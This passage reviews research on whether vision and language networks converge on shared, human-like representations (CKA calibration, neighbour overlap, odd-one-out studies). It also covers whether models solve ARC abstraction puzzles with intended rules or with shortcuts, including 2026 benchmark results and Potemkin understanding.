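Two unrelated networks would still share a few neighbours by chance. With 1,001 items, each item has 1,000 possible neighbours. If $B$'s ten neighbours are unrelated to $A$'s, each of $A$'s neighbours has a 10 in 1,000 chance of being among them. The expected overlap is therefore 0.01, or one shared neighbour for every ten items. Huh and colleagues found that the overlap between vision networks and language models rose as the language models became more capable.

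The agreement is strong enough to help match pictures to words without any examples of the two paired. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, describe an experiment in which Schnaus and colleagues did this by comparing the similarities among pictures with the similarities among words. This is like matching two unlabelled maps of the same cities by the distances between them. With ten categories, the best match was correct for up to 100% of them. A version that sorted small photographs into ten categories was right 51.1% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

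### Similarity by chance

Some of the evidence for convergence came from measures that compare the whole layout of the activations. The most common is centred kernel alignment (CKA). Each network yields a table $K$ of the similarity between every pair of items. After subtracting the averages of the rows and columns to get $\bar{K}$, CKA measures how well two tables agree, much as a correlation would:

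$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\langle \bar{K}_A, \bar{K}_B\rangle}{\|\bar{K}_A\|\,\|\bar{K}_B\|}.$$

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that the CKA score rises with the width of the networks even when they have nothing in common. Suppose each network produces $d$ independent random numbers for each of $n$ items. The expected CKA is roughly $d/(n+d)$, so with 1,024 items it is about 0.06 for 64 numbers per item and 0.5 for 1,024. This happens because random points in a space with many dimensions are all about equally dissimilar to one another. Both networks' similarity tables therefore have large values on the diagonal, where each item is compared with itself, and small values elsewhere, and CKA counts this as agreement. Real activations are less random, so the effect is smaller, but it still grows with width. The overlap expected by chance between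 two networks' sets of $k$ nearest neighbours is $k/(n-1)$ at any width.

Depth inflates both kinds of score. Researchers usually compare every pair of layers and report the best score, because nobody knows in advance which layer of one network should match which layer of another. Two networks with 12 layers each have 144 pairs to compare, and two with 48 layers each have 2,304. Even if the scores were random, the best of 2,304 would usually be higher than the best of 144. Larger networks are generally both wider and deeper, so they can appear to converge when they do not.

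To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that each picture goes with a random one. They apply the same shuffle to every layer, find the best score again, and repeat this many times. The threshold $c$ is roughly the score that only 5% of the shuffles exceed. The calibrated score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - c}{1 - c},\, 0\right).$$

A raw score of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 becomes 0.20, and a perfect score of 1 stays at 1.

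Gröger and colleagues then repeated the original test with 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia and 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration, and they found no systematic increase in calibrated CKA with model size. For neighbour overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that responds only to short distances showed no agreement after calibration, so the networks seemed to agree on which items are neighbours but not on how far apart they are.

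Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed that networks are converging on shared local neighbourhoods. They called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student, who wrote about relations between things. The Platonic hypothesis implies this weaker claim, because two networks with the same overall layout must also have the same neighbourhoods.

### Neighbours, trees and distances

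Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA covers the whole layout and depends on them. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, tried to separate these two differences with a measure that covers all the items but ignores exact distances. It uses the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects every item with the least total length. For 1,024 items, the tree has 1,023 links, and the score is the share of links two networks have in common. All 204 pairs of models scored above chance, and scores generally rose with the models' capability.

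You and colleagues then made distances count. They gave each shared neighbour or link a weight

$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log D_A - \log D_B|}{\tau}\right),$$

where $D_A$ and $D_B$ are the two networks' distances, rescaled to be comparable, and a smaller $\tau$ means a stricter comparison. If one distance is 10% longer than the other, the link counts for 0.91 when $\tau = 1$, 0.39 when $\tau = 0.1$ and almost nothing when $\tau = 0.01$. At these three settings, the average neighbour score fell to 86%, 39% and 6% of its unweighted value, and the tree score fell almost identically. Some fall is inevitable, because a stricter rule can only lower the weights. The more informative result is that the rise with capability also flattened. You and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which items are related, both locally and globally, and much less on distances.

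*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt the global part of this conclusion. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88% of the tree links that the vision and language models shared. The tree score is therefore mostly the neighbour score with $k = 1$. The models shared more of the other links than expected by chance, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that this sharing increases with size.

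Shi and colleagues also dispute that calibration rules out global convergence. The calibrated score depends on the best result over all layers, and the layers that score highest by chance need not be the ones that really agree most. In one family of language models, calibration changed the correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared only the middle layers or only the last layers, the trend kept its sign after calibration. Whether networks converge on a global layout therefore remains open.

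Even the evidence from neighbours depends on how many items the test includes. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke and colleagues, 2026) found that overlap collapses on larger sets if $k$ stays the same. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of this to scale, since ten neighbours are the closest 1% of 1,000 items but the closest 0.01% of 100,000. In the small set, a beagle's neighbours might be other dogs. In the large one, they might all be beagles on lawns, where small differences decide the order. When $k$ grew in proportion to the set, overlap stayed roughly stable in several tests. So the best-supported agreement between networks is fairly coarse. They place dogs near dogs but may differ on which beagles are closest to each other. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that researchers have not agreed on what the networks are supposed to be converging on.

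### Which object is the odd one out?

Agreement among networks would help little if they all organised the world differently from people. Psychologists often use the odd-one-out task to measure how people organise it. The experimenter shows three objects, such as a beagle, a cat and a truck, and asks which is least like the other two. Someone who picks the truck treats the beagle and the cat as the most similar pair. That choice depends on the third object. If a wolf replaced the truck, people would probably pick the cat.

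In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave this task to ChatGPT-3.5 as text and to Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 as pictures. Newer models have since replaced both. The study's 1,854 everyday objects can form 1.06 billion triplets. The researchers collected about 4.7 million judgements from each model, to match the number already collected from 12,340 people.

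They then searched for a short description of each object that would predict the choices. Each description is a list of 66 numbers, none of them negative and most close to zero. To get the similarity $s_{ij}$ of two objects, multiply their lists entry by entry and add up the results. The probability of keeping $i$ and $j$ together and rejecting $k$ is

$$P(\text{keep } i, j) = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{s_{ij}} + e^{s_{ik}} + e^{s_{jk}}}.$$

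If the beagle and the cat have a similarity of 2, and each has a similarity of 0.5 to the truck, the truck is the odd one out with probability 0.69.

Most of the 66 dimensions made sense, although nothing in the procedure requires them to. By looking at the objects with the highest values, the researchers could give a single clear label, such as "animal-related" or "food-related", to 60 of the language model's dimensions, 57 of the multimodal model's and 62 of those derived from people. Of the language model's dimensions, 31 correlated above 0.4 with a human dimension, as did 42 of the multimodal model's.

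The mismatches were mostly about appearance. People had separate dimensions for white, red, black and tubular things. Neither model had dimensions for particular colours, though Gemini, the multimodal model, did have some for shape. ChatGPT-3.5 was given only names and dictionary-style descriptions, so it had little information about the colours of the photographed objects. But Gemini was given the photographs, so missing input can explain only part of the difference. The models also divided some categories more finely than people did, with separate dimensions for vegetables, frozen treats and livestock.

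Comparisons based on words give similar results. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports that representations in language models converge on a shared structure that predicts human judgements, although the models learned only from text. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared models with human ratings of about 4,442 words. They report that the models matched people on features that do not depend on the senses or movement, but not on those that do. A network can apparently learn from text that a lemon is a fruit more easily than what a lemon is like to taste or hold.

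Du and colleagues inferred their dimensions from the models' answers, but a model's activations may be organised differently. In a smaller test with Qwen2-VL, a multimodal model whose activations they could inspect, similarities based on its answers correlated with human ones at 0.70, while those based on its activations correlated at 0.42. These activations came from the part of the model that processes pictures, so the language part may account for the difference. For Llama 3.1, which handles only text, the two correlations were almost equal, at 0.51 and 0.49.

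### Broad categories in vision models

People's concepts form a hierarchy in which a beagle is a dog, a dog is an animal, and an animal is a living thing. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) tested how much of this hierarchy vision models capture. They asked 473 people to pick the odd one out from triplets of pictures. Broad triplets showed three different categories, fine triplets showed a single category, and boundary triplets had two pictures from one category and one from another. The table gives the percentage of triplets on which a model chose the same picture as most people, where guessing would give 33%. The last column shows how often one person agreed with the majority of the other four who saw the same triplet.

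| Triplets | Original models | After training on human-like judgements | One person with the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Fine | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Boundary | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

Most of the original models did well at category boundaries, as expected for the image classifiers, which are trained to tell categories apart. But a classifier can label a lizard, a dog and a cabbage correctly without representing the lizard as closer to the dog than to the cabbage. One classifier scored 36% on the broad triplets, barely better than guessing. Its activations for lizards were close to those for some plants and fruits with similar textures, colours or backgrounds. Muttenthaler and colleagues present the broad relations as the main weakness, although most of the models also fell well short of people on the fine triplets.

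To change this, the researchers started with a large model trained on pictures and text. They fitted a linear transformation, $\mathbf{x}' = W\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}$, that turned its activations $\mathbf{x}$ into ones that better predicted human choices on the same 1,854 objects that Du and colleagues used. Agreement with people rose from 44% to 62%, close to the 67% limit set by people's inconsistency. Since a linear transformation can only reweight and mix what the activations already contain, the model must have encoded much of the relevant information but weighted it differently than people do.

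The adjusted model then served as a teacher. The researchers grouped about 1.3 million photographs into 500 clusters by its activations and drew ten million triplets, each with two photographs from one cluster and one from another. The teacher supplied a probability for each possible choice. Other vision models learned to reproduce these probabilities, with a penalty for moving too far from their original weights.

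After this training, the models' representations of lizards moved close to those of other animals. The models' scores on the broad triplets also rose above the typical person's, which is possible because individuals often deviate from the majority. The models' uncertainty became more human-like too, as its correlation with how long people took over the broad triplets rose from near zero to about 0.5. The new organisation also helped with other tasks. When models learned a category from a single labelled picture, performance improved in 32 of 40 cases. On photographs that vision models tend to misclassify, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

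These improvements are good evidence that networks can acquire a human hierarchy and benefit from it. They also suggest that ordinary training is not enough. Before the additional training, models with different training objectives had dissimilar layouts, and they became much more alike only when they all learned from the same human-like judgements. Adding language did not close the gap either. Two multimodal models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched or slightly outperformed the better original vision models but did clearly worse than the retrained ones.

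### Typical and untypical members

People also consider some members of a category better examples than others. They rate an orange as a better example of a fruit than a squash, and a dress as a better example of clothing than a plaster. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, looked for this pattern in more than 40 language models with 300 million to 72 billion parameters. They digitised three classic psychology studies from the 1970s, covering 1,049 items in 34 categories.

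For the category test, an algorithm grouped the items by their activations, given only the number of groups to form. The researchers scored how well its groups matched the human categories, with 0 for random grouping and 1 for perfect agreement. The models averaged about 0.45 at the input layer, which represents words without context, and about 0.55 at their best layer. Model size mattered surprisingly little. BERT-large, an early model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60 and matched or beat models a hundred times larger. Even Word2Vec and GloVe, which assign each word one fixed vector based on the words that occur near it, came close to modern models. The broad human categories are apparently easy to recover from which words occur near each other.

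For typicality, however, the rank correlation between the models' ordering of items within a category and people's was below 0.2 for most models. This result comes from the input layer, so it may underestimate what the models represent once they have read a word in a sentence. But Du and colleagues found a related difference using the models' answers. For a given object, 3 to 8 dimensions were enough to account for almost all that could be predicted about the language model's choices, compared with 7 to 13 for people's.

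Shani and colleagues explain the lack of nuance as a result of compression. They score any way of dividing items $X$ into categories $C$ by

$$\mathcal{L} = I(X;C) + \beta D,$$

where $I(X;C)$ is the number of bits that the category gives about which item it is, $D$ is the average squared distance from an item to the centre of its category, and $\beta$ sets how much the second term matters. A lower score is better. With eight animals in two groups of four, knowing the group halves the possibilities, so $I$ is 1 bit. With each animal in a group of its own, $D$ falls to zero but $I$ rises to 3 bits. By this measure, the models' groups were more efficient than human categories. Shani and colleagues suggest that people accept some inefficiency in return for concepts that keep more context and suit more purposes.

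The comparison probably favours the models, though. The term $D$ measures distances between activations, and the algorithm that forms the models' groups (k-means) tries to make these distances small. Human categories did not develop to be compact in a language model's activations, so they would probably score worse even if they were highly efficient for people. The typicality result doesn't depend on this measure, so it is better evidence that the models miss something.

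### From texture to shape

Some newer networks are closer to people in how much they rely on shape to recognize objects. In the late 2010s, Robert Geirhos and colleagues found that convolutional networks relied on texture more than shape. When a picture combined the outline of a cat with the skin of an elephant, the networks tended to label it an elephant, whereas people saw a cat. Pajot, Morfoisse and colleagues (2026) note in *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* that vision transformers, a later design, rely more on shape.

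Pajot and colleagues studied whether networks also respond to geometric regularity, such as right angles and parallel sides. They inferred how different two shapes look to people from how quickly and accurately people spotted the odd one out in a display. For 11 kinds of quadrilateral, these differences correlated at nearly 0.9 with the distances between the shapes in the best networks' activations. A symbolic model that lists each shape's geometric properties reached only 0.68. The researchers chose the best layer of each network, which gives networks some advantage, but this seems unlikely to explain so large a gap.

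The amount of training data mattered far more than the design or size of the network. Every network trained on the largest dataset, with about two billion pictures, beat the symbolic model, and those trained on the smallest consistently did worse than it. But even the best networks did worse than people at matching photographs with drawings made of simple shapes, such as a fish made of an ellipse and a triangle. A drawing like this leaves out nearly everything about the fish except the arrangement of its parts.

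### What similarity can prove

Networks may also converge because they learn from the same human choices about what to photograph and how to caption it. Ramidi and Scharp accept that separately trained networks share a structure, but they reject the conclusion that it belongs to reality at a fundamental level. It could instead come from the methods that produce the representations, from the way human brains process information, or from the environments found on Earth.

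Design also affects whether networks converge. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, studied networks that learn to predict what happens next in simulated environments, such as mazes and piles of grains. Each network received its visual input from a different fixed vision model. As they trained on the same prediction task, networks whose input came from transformers generally became more alike, but a network whose input came from ResNet, a convolutional model, did not converge with them.

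Similar representations did not always go with similar performance. In the maze environment, the reference network succeeded on all planning tasks. The network with ResNet input was the least similar to it but succeeded on 76%, while the three most similar networks succeeded on 72 to 74%. In two other environments, the ResNet network was the worst by far. Li, Ma and colleagues therefore added a test called stitching, in which they connected early layers of one network to later layers of another and trained only a small adapter between them. For several pairs of good networks, the combination still planned well, so the later layers could use the output of the other network's early layers. This is stronger evidence of a shared representation than neighbour overlap is, although the adapter may account for some of the success.

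*The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) gives a philosophical reason why similarity between networks is not enough to show what they represent. Suppose a pattern of activations occurs whenever a network sees a dog, and sometimes when it sees a horse in poor light. Jerry Fodor asked what makes such a state represent "dog", which would make it wrong about the horse, when it could equally represent "dog or badly lit horse", which would make it correct in both cases. Comparing two networks cannot settle this, because if both respond to the horse in the same way, they are equally similar whichever of the two the state represents. Landau and Keren argue that the answer depends on what the rest of the system does with the state. If later layers use it to predict barking, that is a reason to think it represents dogs. They recommend studying the mechanisms inside networks, as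 well as what activations contribute to particular tasks.

Comparisons with the brain face the same difficulties. López-Cardona and colleagues reviewed 25 studies that relate language models to brain scans, and several found that larger models predict brain activity better. But one of the 25, by Lin and colleagues, compared trained models with untrained ones of the same design and width, and found that the benefit of scale shrank or even reversed after controlling for width. *Large Language Models Show Signs of Alignment with Human Neurocognition* (2025) compared models with people on abstract patterns. Patterns that the models represented similarly also tended to produce similar responses in recordings from the front of the head. The paper cautions that this match does not identify the cognitive process behind it, and reports that highly accurate models did not necessarily have difficulty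 with the same patterns as people.

Li, Henderson and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Neural Networks Reveal a Cognitive Continuum Toward Human Abstraction*, found a similar split between representations and choices when they compared more than 200 networks with macaques, American adults and children, and the Tsimane, an indigenous people of Bolivia. The subjects had to choose which picture matched a sample, first by visual and semantic similarity, then by the regularity of a shape, and finally by the relation between things. As the tasks became more abstract, the networks' choices moved further from those of American adults, as the macaques' did. Yet the networks' internal structure overlapped with that of every human group. The researchers suggest that networks and people partly share a strategy, but if so, it was least apparent in the networks' choices on the most abstract tasks.

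## Do networks solve new puzzles with abstractions or with shortcuts?

A network can organise pictures and words much as people do and still miss the rule behind an unfamiliar pattern. The best-known test of the ability to find such rules is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. One hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver must work out that rule and apply it to a new grid. The answer counts only if every cell is right.

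*Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (Ahn, Do and colleagues, 2026) describes a puzzle in which any connected group of fewer than three tiles of the same colour turns green. Suppose the first grid of one pair has a red strip of three tiles, two blue tiles side by side and a single yellow tile. In the second grid, the strip is still red and the other three tiles are green. From this pair alone, the rule could be that everything except red turns green. The next pair rules that out, because two red tiles turn green and a blue block of five stays blue. A group's colour, shape and position don't matter. To find the rule, the solver has to treat touching tiles as one object and count the tiles in it.

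Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills from limited experience. By this definition, comparing people and machines is fair only if both start with similar knowledge, so he built the puzzles from core knowledge, such as objects, numbers, simple geometry and goals. He described these assumptions as "designed to be as close as possible to innate human priors" (quoted in Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025, *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*). Ahn and colleagues gave 75 of the puzzles to 260 people, with three attempts at each. Average accuracy was about 90% in a supervised group and 80% online. Many of those who failed a puzzle gave the same wrong answer, which suggests that people share expectations about which rules are likely.

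### How the scores rose

In 2024 a competition offered a large prize for solving more than 85% of a private set of ARC puzzles, and the best entry scored about 54%. Soon afterwards, according to Beger and colleagues, a pre-release version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 88% on a different set of puzzles when run at its high-effort setting.

The second version, ARC-AGI-2, was harder for machines, although *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that people with no training could solve every task in it. The best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24%. TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) reports that a system from the company Poetiq reached 54% in November 2025, on a different test set and at a much higher cost per puzzle. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that four teams passed 85% in the results the ARC Prize Foundation released on 4 December 2026, and that the winner, Yi-Chia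 Chen, scored 91.25%.

ARC-AGI-3, which opened in March 2026, replaced the grid pairs with small turn-based games with no instructions or stated goal. A player has to act, watch what happens, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve all the games. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from 3 September, reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with a setup that preserves its reasoning. Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. By December, GPT-6.2 Astra had a perfect score with the second setup.

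| Model | Date of result | Standard setup | Setup that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |

### What the setup changes

The setup, or harness, is the software that controls which tools a model can use and what information it keeps from one request to the next. With the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The other harness, called a provider adapter, keeps the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that earlier work stays available.

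OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown that GPT-5.6 Sol could solve all six levels of one game when its reasoning was preserved. No leading model on the official leaderboard had solved any level of that game beyond the first. Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026) points out that the adapter made more difference to GPT-6 Astra's score than the amount of reasoning did. With the adapter and its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7%, 34 points more than its best result with the standard harness.

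The adapter gives the model a better memory but no information about the games. Human players also remember why their last move seemed like a good idea, so the adapter score is arguably the fairer measure of whether a model can form the concepts a game requires. The standard score is more useful for comparing models from different companies on equal terms. Scores with the standard harness alone rose from 7.8% to 81.2% in about five months, so the harness doesn't explain all of the progress.

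ARC Prize also reports that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic models. It wrote their mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand to track the state of the game and plan its actions. One such rule might be that a key opens only doors of its own colour. This rule is an abstraction because it leaves out where the keys and doors are and still applies on the next level. People can also read it, at least if they can work out the shorthand. The written rules may not faithfully explain Astra's play, but one could test this by changing a rule in its notes and checking whether its play changes to match.

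Smaller systems do something similar with explicit programs. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) presents a system, built on an open-source language model, that scored 87.22% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard and 75.56% on the ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard. For the grid puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, several copies of the model write programs that transform the grids, test them and revise the results. For the games in ARC-AGI-3, each copy tries short sequences of actions and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. Its weights don't change, so it learns a game entirely through these files and the text in its context. Much of what the system learns about a new game is therefore stored outside the network, where people can inspect it.

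### Right answers from unintended rules

Different rules can produce the same correct grid, so Beger and colleagues asked o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 for their rules as well as their answers. They gave the models 480 test grids from ConceptARC, an easier set of puzzles from 2023 in which each puzzle centres on one of 16 concepts, such as inside and outside, above and below, or same and different. They also had answers and rules from people who had solved the same puzzles as pictures.

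The researchers sorted the rules by hand into those that captured the intended abstraction, those that fitted the demonstrations in some unintended way, and those that didn't fit them. Four graders who independently classified 192 of the rules agreed with one another about 85% of the time.

In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects, which Claude stated correctly. Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by colour, and removing the first two. Colours could be sorted only because the models received each grid as a table of numbers, with 0 for black, 1 for blue and so on. These numbers are arbitrary labels, but Gemini used their order in a rule that happened to fit the demonstrations, then got the test grid wrong. In another puzzle, where the answer is the colour in the middle, Claude listed the least frequent numbers and took the second smallest,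 which happened to give the right answer.

The table shows the results when the models could run Python code. The last column is the share of correct answers whose stated rule was unintended or wrong. The models' shares come from the text puzzles, and the share for people comes from the pictures.

| | Correct from text | Correct from images | Correct answers with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|---|
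| o3 | 75.6% | 29.2% | about 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 5.8% | about 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 6.9% | about 19% |
| People | – | 73% | about 7% |

The human figure is somewhat too low, because the graders could not classify about 19% of the rules behind people's correct answers. Excluding those rules raises it to about 9%, which is still far below the figures for o3 and Gemini. The models also wrote more than people did about cells, rows and numbers, and less about objects and shapes.

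Puzzles about which shape is at the bottom of a stack produced the most unintended rules. Claude solved one by calculating what fraction of its surrounding rectangle each colour filled and choosing the colour with the lowest fraction. This often works because the shapes on top hide part of the one at the bottom. But a thin cross on top of a solid square would fill less of its rectangle than the square, so the rule would wrongly pick the cross.

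Accuracy can also understate how well a model abstracts. When the puzzles were shown as images, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the test grids but produced the correct grid for only 29.2%. For Gemini, the figures were 23.5% and 5.8%. The models often misjudged the size of a grid or put a shape slightly out of place. They had apparently found the abstraction but could not process the images accurately enough to apply it.

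These results depend on whether a model's stated rule describes how it found its answer. In more than 90% of the cases checked, the rule matched the grid the model produced, including when the grid was wrong, but the model could have found the answer another way and then written a rule to fit it. The models also didn't interpret each puzzle consistently. When the researchers ran 48 test cases three times, a model's rule fell into the same group all three times in only about 55% of them.

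One could also object that people saw colours while the models saw numbers, and that people given only the numbers might use the same numerical tricks. The study did not test this. Beger and colleagues reply that they are questioning the inference from high scores to human-like abstraction, and the scores that supported this inference came from the same numerical format. The reply is fair, but we still don't know how much of the difference between people and models is due to the format and how much to the models.

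### A hundred puzzles for each concept

ConceptARC has only ten puzzles for each concept, and they have been public since 2023, so recent models may have seen them in training. To generate new ones, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, wrote a program that combines three components. A layout arranges objects on a grid, a selector picks out some of them, and an action changes those objects. For example, the layout may be a hollow yellow rectangle with red dots inside and around it, the selector may pick the dots inside, and the action may turn them green. A selector that picks objects above a reference object gives a puzzle about above and below instead. The program's collection, ConceptARC-100, has 1,600 puzzles, 100 for each of the 16 concepts. Each puzzle has three demonstrations and ten test grids.

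The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.48% of the test grids. It solved at least one of the ten grids in 93.21% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23.17%. It scored 83% on puzzles about the centre of a grid, 73% on above and below, and 58% on inside and outside. Its worst results were on order (40%), same and different (36%) and counting (33%), which involve comparing objects or keeping a tally. Mondorf and colleagues tested only open-weight models so that others could reproduce the work. The strongest closed models might do much better.

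Small slips can produce a large drop, so the drop from 93% to 23% isn't strong evidence that the model rarely has the right rule. A model that always had the right rule but made a mistake in one grid out of ten would get all ten right only $0.9^{10} \approx 35\%$ of the time. If the model's successes were instead spread evenly over all the puzzles, it would get all ten right about 1% of the time ($0.6348^{10}$). The actual figure of 23% suggests that the model has a reliable grasp of some rules and a partial or unreliable grasp of many others.

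More demonstrations help a great deal. The researchers also trained a small vision network with 18 million parameters from scratch on the puzzles' demonstrations. With three demonstrations per puzzle, it got 17.59% of the test grids right and solved all ten test grids in 2% of the puzzles. With 24, it got 77.4% right and solved all ten in 58.3% of the puzzles, better than any of the language models had done with three. So even a small network can learn many of these rules, but it needs more examples than the puzzles normally provide. On Chollet's definition, ARC should detect this kind of inefficiency.

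### What the activations group together

Mondorf and colleagues then looked at how the models represent the puzzles. They recorded the activations at the end of the third demonstration, when a model has seen everything it needs to work out the rule, and averaged them over eight different sets of demonstrations for the same puzzle. If $h_i$ is the result for puzzle $i$ and $d$ measures the distance between two such vectors, the score for a type of label is the probability that

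$$d(h_i, h_j) < d(h_i, h_k),$$

where puzzle $j$ has the same label as puzzle $i$ and puzzle $k$ has a different one. A score of 50% means that the label has no bearing on how the model arranges the puzzles.

In the early layers of Qwen3.5-27B, puzzles with similar layouts were close together. In later layers, puzzles were grouped mainly by action, such as recolouring, removing or moving objects. At the layer where this grouping was strongest, the score was 73.4% for actions, 64.5% for the 16 concepts and 57.7% for selectors. Puzzles with the same action may also look alike, so the researchers repeated the comparison using only puzzles that closely matched in layout, colours and number of changed cells. The score for actions fell only to 71.6%.

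The models therefore seem to have an abstraction that covers very different puzzles, but it is closer to "move something" than to "inside". In the small vision network, concepts like "inside" appeared as subdivisions of larger clusters. For example, puzzles that thicken the edges of objects formed one cluster, and within it the puzzles about objects inside a region were separate from those about objects outside one.

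The language models may still have the concept "inside". The score depends on the distance between whole activation vectors, so it measures which properties have the largest effect on the arrangement. A relation could be encoded in a single direction that has little effect on the total distance, and later layers could still use it. The evidence is also correlational, as Mondorf and colleagues acknowledge, because they did not change the activations to see whether the answers would change.

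### Missing concepts and mistakes in using them

Researchers also disagree about whether errors on letter-string puzzles show a missing concept or just a slip. If abcd changes to abce, what should ijkl change to? Most people answer ijkm, because the last letter moves one step along the alphabet. Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported in 2023 that GPT-3 solved such analogies as accurately as people. Other researchers, including Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell, then varied the problems, for instance by reordering the alphabet. According to a summary by Beger and colleagues, GPT-3 and GPT-4 did not reliably solve variations that made no difference to people.

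Webb and colleagues replied that a reordered alphabet also tests counting, because the solver has to work out how far apart two letters are in an unfamiliar list. When GPT-4 could run code to count, it solved the altered problems about as well as people. If they are right, the models identified the analogy but failed at the counting. But people managed without a computer, so their idea of "the next one along" still carried over to the new alphabet more easily than the models' did.

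Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, offer a general account of why human tests may mislead when researchers apply them to models. People misunderstand a concept in only a few ways, and consistently. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will define it wrongly and write it wrongly. A few good questions are therefore enough to catch every human misunderstanding. Let $f^*$ be the correct interpretation of a concept, and $\mathcal{F}_h$ the set of interpretations that people might have. A set of questions $S$ is a "keystone" if, for every $f$ in $\mathcal{F}_h$,

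$$f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \quad \Rightarrow \quad f = f^*.$$

A model's interpretation may lie outside $\mathcal{F}_h$. The model can then answer every keystone question correctly and still misunderstand the concept. The paper calls this Potemkin understanding, after the fake villages. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote a line that didn't fit it, and then correctly judged that the line didn't rhyme.

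Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still misclassified about 28% of examples, compared with 50% for random guessing, and failed about 40% of the time when asked to produce or edit an example.

The paper considers two objections. The first is that a correct definition is weak evidence of understanding, since teachers also want to see a student apply a formula a few times. But when the researchers also required correct answers to several classification questions, performance on further questions improved only modestly. The second is that people might fail these tasks too. The paper responds with examples of mistakes that no one who understood the concept would make. This works well for rhymes, but selected examples are weaker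 evidence than human scores would be, and some of the tasks were hard. The task on psychological biases used online forum posts labelled by expert behavioural scientists, and someone who can define the sunk cost fallacy could easily disagree with the experts about whether a post contains it.

Reasoning models contradicted themselves less often. When GPT-4o judged examples it had produced earlier, its judgments contradicted the examples about 32% of the time, compared with 2% or less for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. But R1 was no better than the other models at producing or editing examples, so reasoning seems to have removed most of the self-contradiction but left many of the mistakes.

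*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) applied the idea to ARC. A model had to use a puzzle's hidden rule in five ways: write it as a program, tell valid pairs of grids from invalid ones, make a new pair, repair a faulty pair, and work backwards from an output to a possible input. The paper tested five models from early 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On public ARC puzzles, the models got 63 to 89% of the ordinary test grids right but passed all five tests on only 21 to 58% of the puzzles. On 50 new puzzles, they passed all five tests on 1 to 8%.

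Part of this drop occurs simply because the model has five chances to fail instead of one. To measure this effect, the researchers retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles it had initially passed in full. The model failed at least once in 25.5% of trials when given each of the five tests once, and in 20.2% when given a single type of test five times. Most of the failures on these puzzles therefore seem to come from general unreliability, and only a few from having to use the rule in a new way. The models also mostly ran at low reasoning effort, and the new puzzles have no human score for all five tests.

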